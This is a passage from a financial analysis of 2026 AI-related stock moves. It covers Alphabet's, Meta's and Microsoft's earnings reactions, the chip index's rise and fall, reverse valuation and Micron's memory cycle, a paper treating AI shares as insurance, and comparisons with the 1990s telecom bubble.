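Alphabet had the worst day in its history as a listed company, losing about $500 billion in value. Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) both linked the fall to worries about whether its AI investments would pay off. Yet Alphabet had not raised its capital spending plan for the year. 罗's *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期* (2026) reported that third-quarter capital spending was $51.4 billion, below the $55.8 billion that analysts expected. Alphabet's cloud business, which sells most of its AI computing, took in $30.7 billion, above the forecast of $29.1 billion, and kept 36% of that revenue as operating profit.

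Search growth slowed to 12%, after 19% and 17% in the two previous quarters, and missed the 15% that analysts had expected. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) cites a fear that AI is taking business from Google's search engine. If that fear caused most of the fall in Alphabet's share price, the fall was about AI but was not a bad sign for data centers, because people who ask a chatbot instead of searching still use computing, and probably more of it. Profit also missed forecasts by a wide margin, though much of the shortfall came from an $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's stakes in other companies. However, Alphabet also said its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027, so investors may have revised their estimates for later years even though the 2026 plan stayed the same.

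Microsoft was the closest example in October of a company whose shares rose on higher spending. Its capital spending had more than doubled from a year earlier, and its shares gained about 4% in after-hours trading. But investors had expected it to spend even more, and 罗 thought the lower figure had eased their worries. The size of the shortfall depends on how capital spending is defined. 罗 compared $39.4 billion in cash spending with a forecast of $45.9 billion, a gap of 14%. Chittum used a wider measure, which put spending for the same quarter at $45.2 billion. If the forecast also used that measure, the gap was under 2%.

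The gain did not last through Thursday, when Alphabet fell and Microsoft closed slightly lower. Investors would seem to approve of Microsoft's report if the event window ended on Wednesday evening, but would seem indifferent if it ended at Thursday's close. The longer window includes the reaction to Alphabet's results, which also came out on Wednesday evening. By Thursday's close, investors had also had time to notice weaker details in Microsoft's report, such as a 12% fall in new commercial bookings.

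### Why chip shares fell while buyers kept spending

Asian chip shares had already fallen on October 13. South Korea's Kospi index lost 5.5%, Samsung Electronics 7.4% and SK hynix, another large maker of memory chips, 10.1%. *Tech stocks slide as investors fret AI overspending* (Rao, 2026) gives the common explanation in its headline. On this view, if hyperscalers are building more than they can use, they will eventually stop, and memory makers will lose their best customers.

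Other news that day could also explain the sell-off. *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 7% on semiconductor share sell-off* (Chan, 2026) reported advances by the Chinese memory maker CXMT that could make it a stronger rival to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. A new competitor would lower memory prices regardless of how much hyperscalers spend. Memory makers fell more than the companies that design or manufacture AI processors, which partly supports this explanation. Samsung and SK hynix were down around 8% during trading, while TSMC, which manufactures AI processors for Nvidia and others, was down only 1.6%. In New York the day before, Micron had lost 3.9% and Nvidia 1.3%. But SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 8% and has no memory business, so CXMT's advances can't explain all the losses.

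Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, blamed the fall on concerns over OpenAI's revenue and the end of share buybacks by Korean chip makers, according to Yonhap's *Seoul shares dip over 5% on tech sell-off* (2026). The end of a buyback can lower a share price without any news about demand, because a steady buyer leaves the market. Foreign investors sold a net $3.4 billion of Korean shares that day. Two days later the Kospi fell another 7.6%, after high US inflation figures had pushed the yield on ten-year government bonds above 5.3%. Lee (2026), in *Black Thursday*, counted seven straight daily losses totaling about 20%. Because several events moved the market that week, an event study of October 13 alone would have little chance of isolating the effect of fears about overspending.

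The causes of the October 22 fall are easier to narrow down. The chip index lost 6.7% the day after Meta's report, its steepest fall since June 23, and closed at 10,731.98, about 27% below its June record. Yet nearly two out of three companies in the S&P 500 rose, and the ten-year government bond yield fell from 5.13% to 4.96%. That rules out higher interest rates and a broad sell-off, the usual other explanations when buyers and suppliers fall together. Either investors thought less of AI companies' prospects, or they wanted to own fewer AI shares for some other reason. The sell-off probably caused part of the drop in yields, since investors leaving AI shares bought government bonds for safety.

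All 30 companies in the chip index fell, losing a combined $817 billion in value, according to 金融界's *Meta财报引发美股科技股抛售，纳指跌2.6%创6月以来最大单日跌幅* (2026). That is more than the four hyperscalers planned to spend in all of 2026. If Meta's new plan was the cause, the reaction looks odd at first, because the plan raised the midpoint of its capital spending range by $2.5 billion, and most of that money would go to suppliers.

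The Gordon formula helps explain this reaction. The share in the earlier example has a price of $100, a dividend of $4 next year and expected growth of 5%. If higher orders raise next year's dividend by 2% but leave later dividends unchanged, the share gains about 7 cents. If investors lower their forecast of long-run growth from 5% to 4.7%, the share loses about $7. A supplier can therefore gain orders and lose value on the same day if the news makes investors doubt that orders will keep growing.

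Meta's report gave investors some reason for doubt. It showed negative free cash flow alongside the higher spending plan, and it announced a new class of shares, partly to raise money for AI. A buyer that spends more than it earns can keep increasing its orders only while others are willing to finance it, and borrowing had become expensive. Associated Press' *Worldwide drops for AI stocks send Wall Street toward its worst day* (2026) listed the cost of borrowing to build data centers among investors' main worries that day.

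The hyperscalers had also stopped raising the spending plans that their suppliers benefit from. They added at least $80 billion to their 2026 plans between January and July, but almost nothing after that. If the four companies spend what they planned in October, their fourth-quarter total will be between $205 billion and $225 billion, close to the third quarter's $210 billion. The true figure may well be higher, because Fitzgerald's count of past spending includes Amazon's finance leases, while Amazon's $220 billion plan covers only cash spending. Still, steady spending plans can disappoint investors in shares priced for rapid growth.

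Some of the bad news came from Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories. Its results were slightly better than analysts expected, but the midpoint of its profit forecast for the next quarter was slightly below their estimates. By mid-afternoon its shares were down 11.6%. They had gained 52.4% since the start of the year, so investors had already priced in a good deal of growth. The chip index would probably have fallen that day even if Meta had not changed its spending plan.

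A week later, chip shares did not move together. KLA, which also makes chip equipment, rose 5.5% on the day of Alphabet's record fall because its own profit beat forecasts. Marvell lost 13%, but that may have had little to do with Alphabet. 罗 reported that Marvell had already dropped more than 8% the evening before, on news that it was in talks to buy Lumentum, a maker of lasers for data centers. Shares often fall when a company is about to make a large purchase.

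### Do falling shares restrain spending?

Some investors think reactions like these discipline managers. Shareholders sell when managers spend without a clear prospect of profit, and managers learn to be careful. Angelo Kourkafas, a strategist at the brokerage Edward Jones, described the market on October 22 as weighing the cost of AI infrastructure against uncertainty about when it would earn a return. The business software company Oracle provided some support for this view on October 28. It forecast that its free cash flow would turn positive in its 2028 financial year and that its capital spending would fall the year after, and its shares rose by as much as 13% during the day. But Oracle also set high targets for revenue and profit at the same event, which may explain part of the rise. A week earlier, Tesla had cut its 2026 spending plan from $25 billion to $20 billion, yet its shares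 fell 3.1%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings*.

The rival view is that investors care about growth and margins and accept almost any spending that produces them. Cloud growth alone doesn't explain October's share price moves well. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled and its shares had their worst day ever, while Microsoft's Azure grew half as fast and its shares hardly moved. Company-wide results fit the moves better. Alphabet and Amazon missed forecasts for both revenue and profit and fell heavily, Meta missed on profit and fell, and Microsoft beat both forecasts and initially rose. But Microsoft was also the only one of the four to lower its spending plan, so these four reports can't separate the effect of good results from the effect of lower spending.

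The two views also overlap, because capital spending reduces profit in later years. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its useful life through a yearly charge called depreciation. Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If nearly all of the $51.4 billion was for infrastructure, the servers and networking equipment bought that quarter will reduce operating profit by about $5.5 billion a year until 2032. An investor who sells because margins are shrinking may be reacting to spending decisions made a year or two earlier.

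Meta (2026) reported that costs rose 68% in the third quarter, far faster than revenue, and that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributed the squeeze on profit to both AI and billions of dollars in settlements. Legal settlements are not evidence about the return on data centers, but they lower the same profit figure that investors compare with forecasts.

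Older research suggests that investors do not generally dislike capital spending. A 1985 event study by the economists John McConnell and Chris Muscarella examined several hundred announcements by US companies between 1975 and 1981. On average, an industrial company's shares rose when it announced a larger capital budget than expected and fell when it announced a smaller one. Oil companies were an exception. Their shares tended to fall when they raised spending on exploration, which other economists later took as a sign that investors thought the industry was drilling too much. On this evidence, it would be unusual if shares consistently fell when companies raised AI spending, and it would suggest that shareholders expect the extra money to earn less than it costs.

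A researcher could test for such a pattern by comparing each company's abnormal return with the surprises in its spending plan, its cloud or advertising growth, and its profit. The four hyperscalers had 20 results days between October 2025 and October 2026, which is a small sample for estimating three effects. The effective sample is even smaller because the companies report within days of each other and their shares react to each other's news.

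For falling share prices to discipline spending, managers must also respond to them, and so far their plans show little sign that they do. After its shares slid in October 2025, Meta announced a 2026 spending plan well above the $97 billion analysts had expected, then raised it further. Its shareholders have few means to object. Kiplinger reported that Meta created its new non-voting shares partly to preserve chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's voting control. But if Meta sells such shares to pay for data centers, their price will matter more than before, because after a 7% fall it would have to sell about 7.5% more of them to raise the same amount.

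Existing contracts limit how quickly the companies could change their spending plans. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, and Meta disclosed about $825 billion in commitments, most of it for AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts "We can fund this plan" and said to expect meaningfully more spending in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars that year. The plans might have been larger if share prices had held up, but nobody can observe that. Microsoft's $5 billion cut was the only one among the four that month. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed it to late deliveries of capacity from outside providers and said demand still exceeded supply.

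## What chip shares assumed at their June 2026 peak

In the first half of 2026, chip makers' share prices rose much faster than hyperscalers' spending plans. The chip index ended 2025 at about 7,083. Ehsan reports that it first closed above 10,000 on April 23 and reached its record close of 14,634.72 on June 22, 107% above its level at the end of 2025.

Almost all of the index's gain in 2026 came after March. With one trading day left in June, it was up 94% for the year and 81% for the quarter, so it had gained only about 7% in the first three months. Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026) reported a final second-quarter gain of 87.8%, the largest in records going back to 1994, which include the dot-com boom.

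### A rally led by memory

Nvidia had little part in it. Advisor Perspectives' *Chip Stocks’ Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings* (2026) gives these figures for the end of June. The forward price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by analysts' forecast of earnings per share for the next twelve months.

| | Gain in 2026 to late June | Forward price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|
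| Chip index | 94% | 26 |
| Micron | 301% | 8 |
| Intel | 257% | 100 |
| Broadcom | 7.6% | not given |
| Nvidia | 4.5% | 18 |

Nvidia was the weakest share in the index. Sean Sun, a portfolio manager at Thornburg Investment Management, explained that investors were favoring companies whose products were in short supply. Data centers needed more memory than the industry could make, and new memory factories are slow and expensive to build, so memory prices jumped. Micron earned $25.11 a share in its quarter to May 2026, up from $1.91 a year earlier.

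Micron's accounts suggest how much of this came from higher prices. *费城半导体指数飙升81%，“三巨头”市值暴增2万亿领涨美股芯片股* (后, 2026) reports that Micron's revenue more than quadrupled in a year, while its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the chips) rose from 39% to 84.9%. If a batch of chips cost $61 to make and sold for $100, its price would have to rise to about $404, at the same cost, for the margin to reach 84.9%. On that assumption, most of Micron's extra revenue came from charging about four times as much for its chips rather than from selling more of them. Its costs and product mix surely changed too, so this is only a rough guide.

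Part of the increase in hyperscalers' capital spending went to those higher memory prices and added no computing capacity. Vanguard calculated that the Magnificent Seven returned −1% in the first half of the year, compared with 9% for the S&P 500. Buyers' shares can lag like this even if AI turns out to be very profitable overall, because a shortage moves profit from buyers to suppliers.

### The setback of June 4 and 5

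The rise had one serious interruption before the peak. Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for hyperscalers, reported demand for them below investors' high expectations. Chip shares dropped on Thursday, June 4. *Chip stocks fall after extended rally* (Capelouto, 2026) attributed the drop to new doubts about whether the AI spending boom could last. On Friday the index lost 10.3%, its worst day since March 2020. *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (Reuters, 2026) put the two-day loss at 12%.

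The timing of the fall doesn't fit well with Broadcom's report as the explanation. FRED's *PHLX Semiconductor 2.0x Daily Leveraged (NASDAQSOX2DL)* tracks an index built to move twice as much as the chip index each day. It fell 4.3% on Thursday, the first day investors could react to the report, which implies that the chip index lost only about 2.2%. Most of the fall came on Friday, when the main news was a stronger jobs report than economists had expected. The S&P 500 lost 2.6% that day. Ma (2026) described the fall as a sell-off over worries about how long the AI boom would last, compounded by worries that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates.

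Micron fell 13% on Friday and Nvidia only 6%. Fear of higher interest rates could explain a broad fall in chip shares, but not why Micron fell further. Micron's price was low relative to the profits expected within a year, so interest rates should have affected it less than most. But it had risen far more than Nvidia, which suggests investors were taking profits on the year's biggest winners. Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at Wells Fargo, took this view in Reuters' *Chip slump erases $1.3tn in stock market value*. He called the sector "way overbought" but did not think the bull market was over.

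The chip index regained about half of Friday's loss on Monday, judging by the same leveraged index. It set its record two weeks later, despite any doubts Broadcom had raised about demand for AI chips.

### Forecasts that rose as fast as prices

Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya called the rally "earnings-led" in a May report covered by Webull. The index then traded at about 25.6 times forward earnings, roughly the same as in January. At the end of June the ratio was about 26. The index had been 6.5% higher at its record close a week earlier, so the ratio at the peak would have been near 28 if forecasts did not change that week.

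Chip share prices almost doubled while their ratio to forecast earnings stayed the same, so forecast earnings must have almost doubled too. Part of that increase came from the forecast period moving forward by half a year. In January the next twelve months covered 2026, but by the end of June they included half of 2027, when analysts expected chip makers to earn 49% more than in 2026. This shift alone raised forecast earnings by about 25%. The rest of the increase came from analysts raising their forecasts for any given period by roughly half.

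They had also become more optimistic about 2027. In April they had expected earnings to rise 35% that year. Raising that to 49% increases forecast 2027 profit by 10%, on top of the effect of any change to the 2026 forecast.

Investors were paying the same multiple as in January for a much larger forecast profit, which makes sense only if they expected the larger profit to last. They could therefore have become more optimistic even though a higher ratio does not explain the rally. The forecasts are not independent evidence that the profit would last, because analysts raise them when memory prices rise and when companies raise their own guidance, and the same events lift the shares. The fund manager Manulife told a newspaper that technology shares could fall back quickly if investors projected optimistic profit forecasts too far into the future.

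In June, analysts expected chip makers' revenue to grow 37% in 2027. A few weeks later, UBS forecast that capital spending by hyperscalers, which buy the chips, would grow 25% that year. Both forecasts could be right only if chips made up a larger share of each data center's cost or other customers bought much more. Fitzgerald later estimated that the four largest hyperscalers would spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which implies growth of about 37%. The revenue forecast was therefore not absurd, but it left little room for hyperscalers to slow their spending.

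### Working backward from a price

An analyst normally values a company by forecasting its cash flow and calculating a price from the forecast. The analyst can also start with the market price and solve for the implied expectation, which is the growth an investor would have to expect to consider the price fair.

Let F be next year's free cash flow, h its yearly growth up to year ten, g its growth after that and r the required return. The value of the company is then

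P = F/(1 + r) + F(1 + h)/(1 + r)² + … + F(1 + h)⁹/(1 + r)¹⁰ + F(1 + h)⁹(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

The last term is the Gordon formula applied to everything after year ten, discounted to today. The equation can't be solved directly for h, so the analyst tries values until the right side equals the market price.

A hypothetical company worth $5 trillion will have $150 billion next year in free cash flow, the cash left after all costs and investments. If its investors require a 9% annual return and its cash flow grows by 3% a year after year ten, its price implies growth of about 13.3% a year until then, which takes yearly cash flow to about $460 billion. Gartner (2026) put worldwide chip sales at $793 billion in 2025, with AI chips making up nearly a third. The company's yearly free cash flow would therefore have to reach more than half of the whole industry's 2025 sales.

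That sounds demanding, but the figure depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can observe.

| Required return | Growth that justifies $5 trillion | Cash flow in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10.3% a year | about $360 billion |
| 9% | 13.3% a year | about $460 billion |
| 10% | 16.0% a year | about $570 billion |

An analyst who keeps the 13.3% forecast but requires a 10% return gets a value of about $4.2 trillion, some 16% less. Investors could therefore cut the company's value by $800 billion without lowering their forecasts of chip orders. Assumptions about the distant future matter just as much, because about two-thirds of the $5 trillion comes from cash flow after year ten. Assuming final growth of 4% instead of 3% adds about $700 billion.

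This is the joint hypothesis problem again. The formula has three unknowns and the market price is only one number, so the analyst has to assume two of the unknowns to find the third. The method is still useful because it turns the vague question of whether a share is expensive into a definite claim about growth that people can debate. It is less useful for judging investors' confidence, since confident investors who demand a high return and doubtful investors who accept a low one could arrive at the same price.

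### How much AI revenue the spending needs

Buyers' spending allows a similar calculation. The condition in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* was that AI revenue must cover the wear on the equipment, the running costs and the return on the capital each year. The four largest hyperscalers planned to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Suppose that 65% of it goes on servers and networking equipment that last six years, as at Alphabet, and the rest on buildings and power systems that last twenty. Suppose also that running costs are 10% of the investment, as in the invented data center earlier, and that the cost of capital is 9%. The yearly revenue needed is then

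$79 billion + $13 billion + $73 billion + $66 billion = $231 billion

for equipment, buildings, running costs and capital. If servers last only four years, the total rises to about $270 billion. Each further year of spending at this level adds a similar amount until the oldest equipment wears out. Alphabet's cloud business, by comparison, was taking in about $123 billion a year by the autumn, and not all of that was for AI.

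In 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, proposed a quicker rule for estimating how much yearly revenue the companies using the chips would need. He doubled Nvidia's yearly data-center sales to cover the other costs of a data center, then doubled the result so that those companies could earn a gross margin of 50%. With sales of $150 billion, this gave $600 billion. In one quarter of 2026, Nvidia's sales were $96.2 billion. At that rate, the rule would give about $1.5 trillion a year, if nearly all of the sales were for data centers.

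The two results are closer than they look because Cahn's is the total that one year's purchases must bring in over their lifetime, while the $231 billion is a yearly amount. Over six years, it comes to about $1.4 trillion. The investment bank JPMorgan also used a yearly amount, estimating in November 2025 that AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to return 10%. Hyperscalers have since raised their spending plans a good deal, so the required revenue should have risen too.

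Revenue that nobody labels as AI is hard to count in all such estimates. Meta uses its data centers largely to choose posts and sell advertising, so the return appears in its advertising sales. Comparing the required revenue with sales of AI services therefore overstates the shortfall for Meta, and probably for Alphabet. Some of the $730 billion also pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

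Chip makers' share prices, unlike their 2026 profits, depended on whether this revenue would arrive, because most of the shares' value came from expected orders for data centers that nobody had started to build.

### Why a cheap chip share can be a warning

At the end of June, Micron traded at about eight times forward earnings, one of the lowest ratios among large companies. The S&P 500 traded at 20 times. Advisor Perspectives reported that some Wall Street professionals saw Micron's low ratio as a warning that its revenue and profits had peaked.

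*Knacke's money maps* describes the usual sequence in the chip industry's history. Strong demand leads chip makers to build factories, the factories open at about the same time, and memory prices collapse. Chips stockpiled in good times push prices down further in bad ones, as Yardeni QuickTakes' *Just Another AI (Mania?) Day* explained in October 2025. A half-empty factory costs nearly as much to own as a full one, so profits swing much more than sales. Investors know this, so they do not pay a full multiple for profits they expect to disappear. The price-earnings ratio is therefore lowest when profits are near their peak and highest near the bottom, when there are hardly any profits to divide by.

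Micron went through such a cycle in 2018. Its shares peaked in May at about $62, less than 5.5 times the $11.51 a share it earned in the financial year that ended that August. Then memory prices fell, and by late December the shares had lost about half their value. Micron earned $5.51 a share the following financial year and $2.37 the year after that, so the peak price was about 11 times the first year's earnings and 26 times the second's.

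Knacke thinks that investors in 2026 were again betting on a bust, since Samsung and SK hynix also traded at single-digit multiples. But investors may have expected a milder decline. A company that paid out all its earnings, with no change in earnings over time, would be worth 11.1 times earnings if investors required a 9% return (1/0.09). A ratio of eight would be fair if Micron's earnings stayed at the forecast level for two years and then fell permanently by a third. Two-thirds of $25.11 is still almost nine times what Micron earned in the same quarter of 2025.

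Investors would have paid only about 2.5 times earnings if they had been certain that earnings would fall back to their 2025 level after two years, and 11.1 times if they had been certain that profits would last. A ratio of eight corresponds to a chance of roughly 36% of a full bust and 64% of lasting profits. Memory companies also have to spend part of their earnings on factories instead of paying it to shareholders, so investors probably expected profits to be more durable than this simple calculation implies. Micron's shares looked cheap because investors expected profits to fall from an extraordinary level, but they still expected much of the boom to be permanent.

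Chip shares as a group were priced well above their usual multiple of expected profits. Yardeni QuickTakes put the forward price-earnings ratio of chip makers in the S&P 500 at around 15 between the financial crisis and the pandemic, and at 30 in October 2025. The chip index, which covers a somewhat different group of companies, was at 26 in June 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 19. Because the industry is cyclical and profits were at a record, paying such a high multiple required much more optimism than it would have in a recession. But the index ratio describes few of the individual companies, which ranged from Micron at eight to the processor designer Arm at more than 140.

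### Whether AI has ended the cycle

A ratio of 26 is easier to defend if AI has made demand for chips steadier. Micron has tried to make its business less cyclical. It closed its consumer business after 29 years to concentrate on data centers, and it was moving from selling chips at current market prices to long-term contracts. It could reportedly meet only 50% to 75% of its customers' demand in 2026, but it planned to build new factories slowly enough that supply would not overtake demand.

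Long contracts make next year's profits more certain, but they offer less protection in a real slump, when customers with too many chips have strong reason to renegotiate. Micron also controls only its own factories. If it builds slowly while memory sells at a gross margin of 85%, its competitors have a strong incentive to build quickly and take its customers. Profits from the 2026 shortage also pay for the new factories that would end it. SK hynix was seeking to raise $29.4 billion from a share listing in the United States, and CXMT in China was catching up.

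The argument about demand is the same one about efficiency that followed DeepSeek's R1. Knacke cites TurboQuant, a Google method that reduces the memory AI models need, as a reason demand might not grow forever. He weighs this against the Jevons effect and concludes that nobody knows which will be stronger. But a memory bust can happen even while demand is growing if supply grows faster for a while, as it has in the past.

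CJ Muse, a technology analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald quoted by Advisor Perspectives, said investors were most concerned about whether hyperscalers would sustain and increase their investments beyond 2026, but did not expect the spending to end soon. Axios cited research linking rising share issuance, high volatility and accelerating gains to booms that later collapse. Formal bubble tests try to detect this pattern.

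### Shares as insurance against AI

All of these readings assume that people buy AI shares because they expect profits. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) proposes that some people may instead buy them as insurance, because they fear that AI will take their income and expect the shares to pay off if it does. A high price for AI shares could therefore reflect worry about AI rather than optimism about the companies' profits.

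Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest. In the preface, Chen acknowledges that the paper's result on whether households would block AI development is wrong as stated. That result is separate from the one about share prices.

The model has four main premises:

- Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy much more productive.
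- The leap moves income from ordinary investors to the owners of private AI companies, so that investors become poorer although the economy grows.
- Listed AI companies gain from the leap and pay out a larger part of the economy's income.
- Ordinary investors cannot buy the private stakes that gain most, such as founders' shares or companies that do not exist yet, so listed AI shares are the best protection they can get.

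In the paper's main example, total consumption rises by 50% after the leap, but the typical household's share of it halves, so its own consumption falls by 25%. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have become poorer. At the risk aversion assumed in the model, it is worth (1/0.75)⁴, or about 3.2 times as much as before. Dividends from listed AI companies grow from 15% to 32% of the total. Because the economy is also 50% larger, their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while those of other companies rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay much more when people need the money most, so investors accept a lower average return on them.

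The resulting premium depends strongly on how likely people think the leap is. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, AI shares trade at 1.1 times the price-dividend ratio of other shares. This multiple rises to 1.4 at 0.5% and 2.0 at 1%. Such a premium would distort estimates of the growth that share prices imply. If it reduced the required return on the hypothetical $5 trillion company from 9% to 8%, the growth needed to justify its price would fall from 13.3% to 10.3% a year. An analyst who still assumed 9% would overestimate the implied growth by three percentage points, because they would attribute to optimism about profits a price that partly reflects fear of the leap.

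Several things would weaken the effect. One is the chance, which Chen includes, that the leap ends in human extinction and makes all shares worthless. If a fifth of leaps end that way, the ratio at a 1% yearly chance of a leap falls from 2.0 to 1.7. Government payments to people who lose income would reduce the need for insurance, and so would access to private AI companies. The premium should therefore shrink somewhat as AI labs list their shares, though investors still couldn't buy founders' stakes or shares in future companies.

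The third premise seems weakest for chip makers. A leap in AI might make computing far more valuable, or it might allow the same work to be done with far fewer chips. Chip shares could lose value in the second case, which makes them poor insurance against the leap. The size of the premium is also largely an assumption, because the paper does not estimate how likely investors think a singularity is or how much they expect to lose. In a more extreme case, where the economy grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves, the calculation gives no finite price for AI shares. As evidence, the paper compares the Nasdaq Composite with the S&P 500 since 2015, but it acknowledges that faster profit growth explains part of the gap.

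Prices in June 2026 give only limited support to the idea that investors hold chip shares as insurance in case AI suddenly becomes much more powerful. Insurance could help explain why the chip index traded at 26 times forward earnings instead of its usual 19. It can't explain much of the rise in prices since January, because the ratio barely changed over that period while forecast profits nearly doubled. Nor does it easily explain the differences between companies. Nvidia would seem to be the obvious share to own as insurance, yet it traded at 18 times forward earnings, its lowest ratio since 2018 and below that of the S&P 500.

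## The 1990s telecom boom and statistical tests for a bubble

In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, as in the AI buildout, companies spent heavily on infrastructure before they knew how much customers would pay to use it. Telephone companies and their new competitors laid fiber-optic cable and bought equipment for the internet traffic they expected. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the start of the boom to 1997, after changes in technology and regulation, and the start of a dramatic bust to 2000. They also report that market forecasts of the industry's future proved highly inaccurate.

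### Which fell first, shares or spending

Technology shares peaked at different times. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) lists every US industry between 1928 and 2012 whose shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. Four of these industries belonged to the internet boom.

| Industry | Passed the threshold | Peak | Further gain before the peak | Largest fall within two years of passing the threshold |
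|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer software | March 1999 | February 2000 | 59% | 60% |
| Measuring and control equipment | February 2000 | February 2000 | none | 61% |
| Electronic equipment, including chips | December 1999 | March 2000 | 31% | 75% |
| Computer hardware | March 1999 | August 2000 | 113% | 68% |

The electronic equipment group covers makers of telephone equipment as well as chips. Telephone companies, which bought that equipment, are not on the list, which means that as a group they never beat the market by as much. Suppliers had the most extreme gains, as they did in early 2026. The falls in the last column are minimums. For software and hardware, the count stops in March 2001, but *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) puts the low point of the Nasdaq index in 2002. Telecom shares lost $4 trillion worldwide, according to Noam (2006).

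Spending turned down later. US business investment in communications equipment grew by 10.5% a year from 1995 and reached $116.8 billion in 2000, according to *Communications Equipment*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Telecom companies' capital spending also peaked in 2000, according to Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*. By then people were noticing a slowdown, but contracts of two to three years still bound the companies to complete their networks. The purchase commitments that Alphabet and Meta disclosed in October 2026 could delay a downturn in the same way.

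The spending cuts hit equipment makers first. Lightwave's *A graph is worth a thousand words* compared capital spending by wireline carriers, which run fixed networks, with sales of wireline equipment.

| | 2000 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers' capital spending | $65.6bn | $57.9bn | −12% |
| Equipment sales | $40.3bn | $24.1bn | −40% |
| Difference (construction, computers, software, services) | $25.3bn | $33.8bn | +34% |

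The two sets of figures come from different surveys, so the last row is rough. It suggests that carriers kept paying to finish networks while cutting equipment orders. Suppliers' sales fell more than three times as fast as their customers' capital spending. A hyperscaler with half-finished data centers could likewise complete the buildings and put off buying chips, and its total capital spending would barely change.

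Companies further up the supply chain lost money too. JDS Uniphase made optical components and sold them mainly to equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel. CNNMoney (2001) reported that the company lost $7.9 billion in the quarter to June 2001 and wrote off $44.8 billion of assets, after spending $63 billion on acquisitions in 2000.

Whether share prices gave early warning depends on the shares. Chip and telecom equipment shares peaked in March 2000, about six months before total US business investment began to shrink. Computer hardware shares didn't peak until August, which left little time to act. According to *Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble*, a 2003 study for Congress, real business investment fell in nine of the ten quarters from the fourth quarter of 2000. Shares fell before recorded spending did, but perhaps no earlier than suppliers' order books, because carriers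 place orders well before they record the spending. Annual figures don't show in which month orders peaked.

The fall in share prices may also have caused some of the later cuts in capital spending. A carrier that pays for its network with loans and new shares has to build less when investors stop providing that money. Noam estimates that the industry accumulated over $1 trillion in debt. Capital spending eventually dropped by half, and the industry did not stabilize until 2004.

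### False alarms before 2000

In the spring of 2000, investors had some reason to ignore falling prices, because an earlier fall had been a false alarm. The Nasdaq Composite lost almost 30% between July and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed, but telecom companies kept raising their capital spending until 2000. Nvidia's 17% share price fall in January 2025 was a similar false alarm, at least for chip sales up to mid-2026.

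High prices were no better as a signal. Greenwood and colleagues recall that Robert Shiller drew attention to high US share prices in December 1996, and prices then doubled. Software shares had also passed the doubling threshold in October 1992, and they gained another 42% over the next two years without ever falling more than 8%. An investor who mistook that run-up for a bubble would have sold more than seven years before the industry's peak.

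### What follows when an industry's shares double

Eugene Fama, who doubts that bubbles exist, defines one as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Greenwood and colleagues tested whether such declines are predictable. They sorted US shares from 1926 to 2014 into 48 industries and kept those with at least ten companies. To pass their threshold, an industry had to double, beat the market, and be up at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition excludes recoveries from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the two years after an industry passed the threshold.

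The sample had 40 such run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash. An industry picked at random had a 14% chance of crashing in any two-year period. The table shows how the chance of a crash changes with the size of the run-up. Its last column comes from a second sample, of foreign industries since 1985.

| Minimum two-year gain, both in total and relative to the market | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Average return relative to the market, next two years | Share that crashed outside the US |
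|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% | 67% |

Fama is right about average returns, because industries whose stocks had doubled went on to match the market on average. The 21 that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years and the other 19 gained 46%, so the losses and gains almost exactly cancel out. Returns were worse after larger run-ups, but in the US data the shortfall can't be distinguished from chance. The shortfall is clearer abroad, where industries that had gained at least 150% did 14% worse than the market.

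These probabilities are imprecise. Twelve crashes in 15 run-ups are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%, even if the run-ups were independent. They were not independent, because eight of the 21 crashes after a doubling came from two booms, in the late 1920s and the late 1990s.

The chip index very probably passed the 100% threshold by June 2026. It gained 107% in less than six months, while the S&P 500 returned 9% in the first half of the year, and the definition allows two years for the rise. At the end of November, the chip index was 35.5% below its record. A close below about 8,781 would bring the fall to 40%, although the original test used monthly returns for whole industries rather than an index's daily closes.

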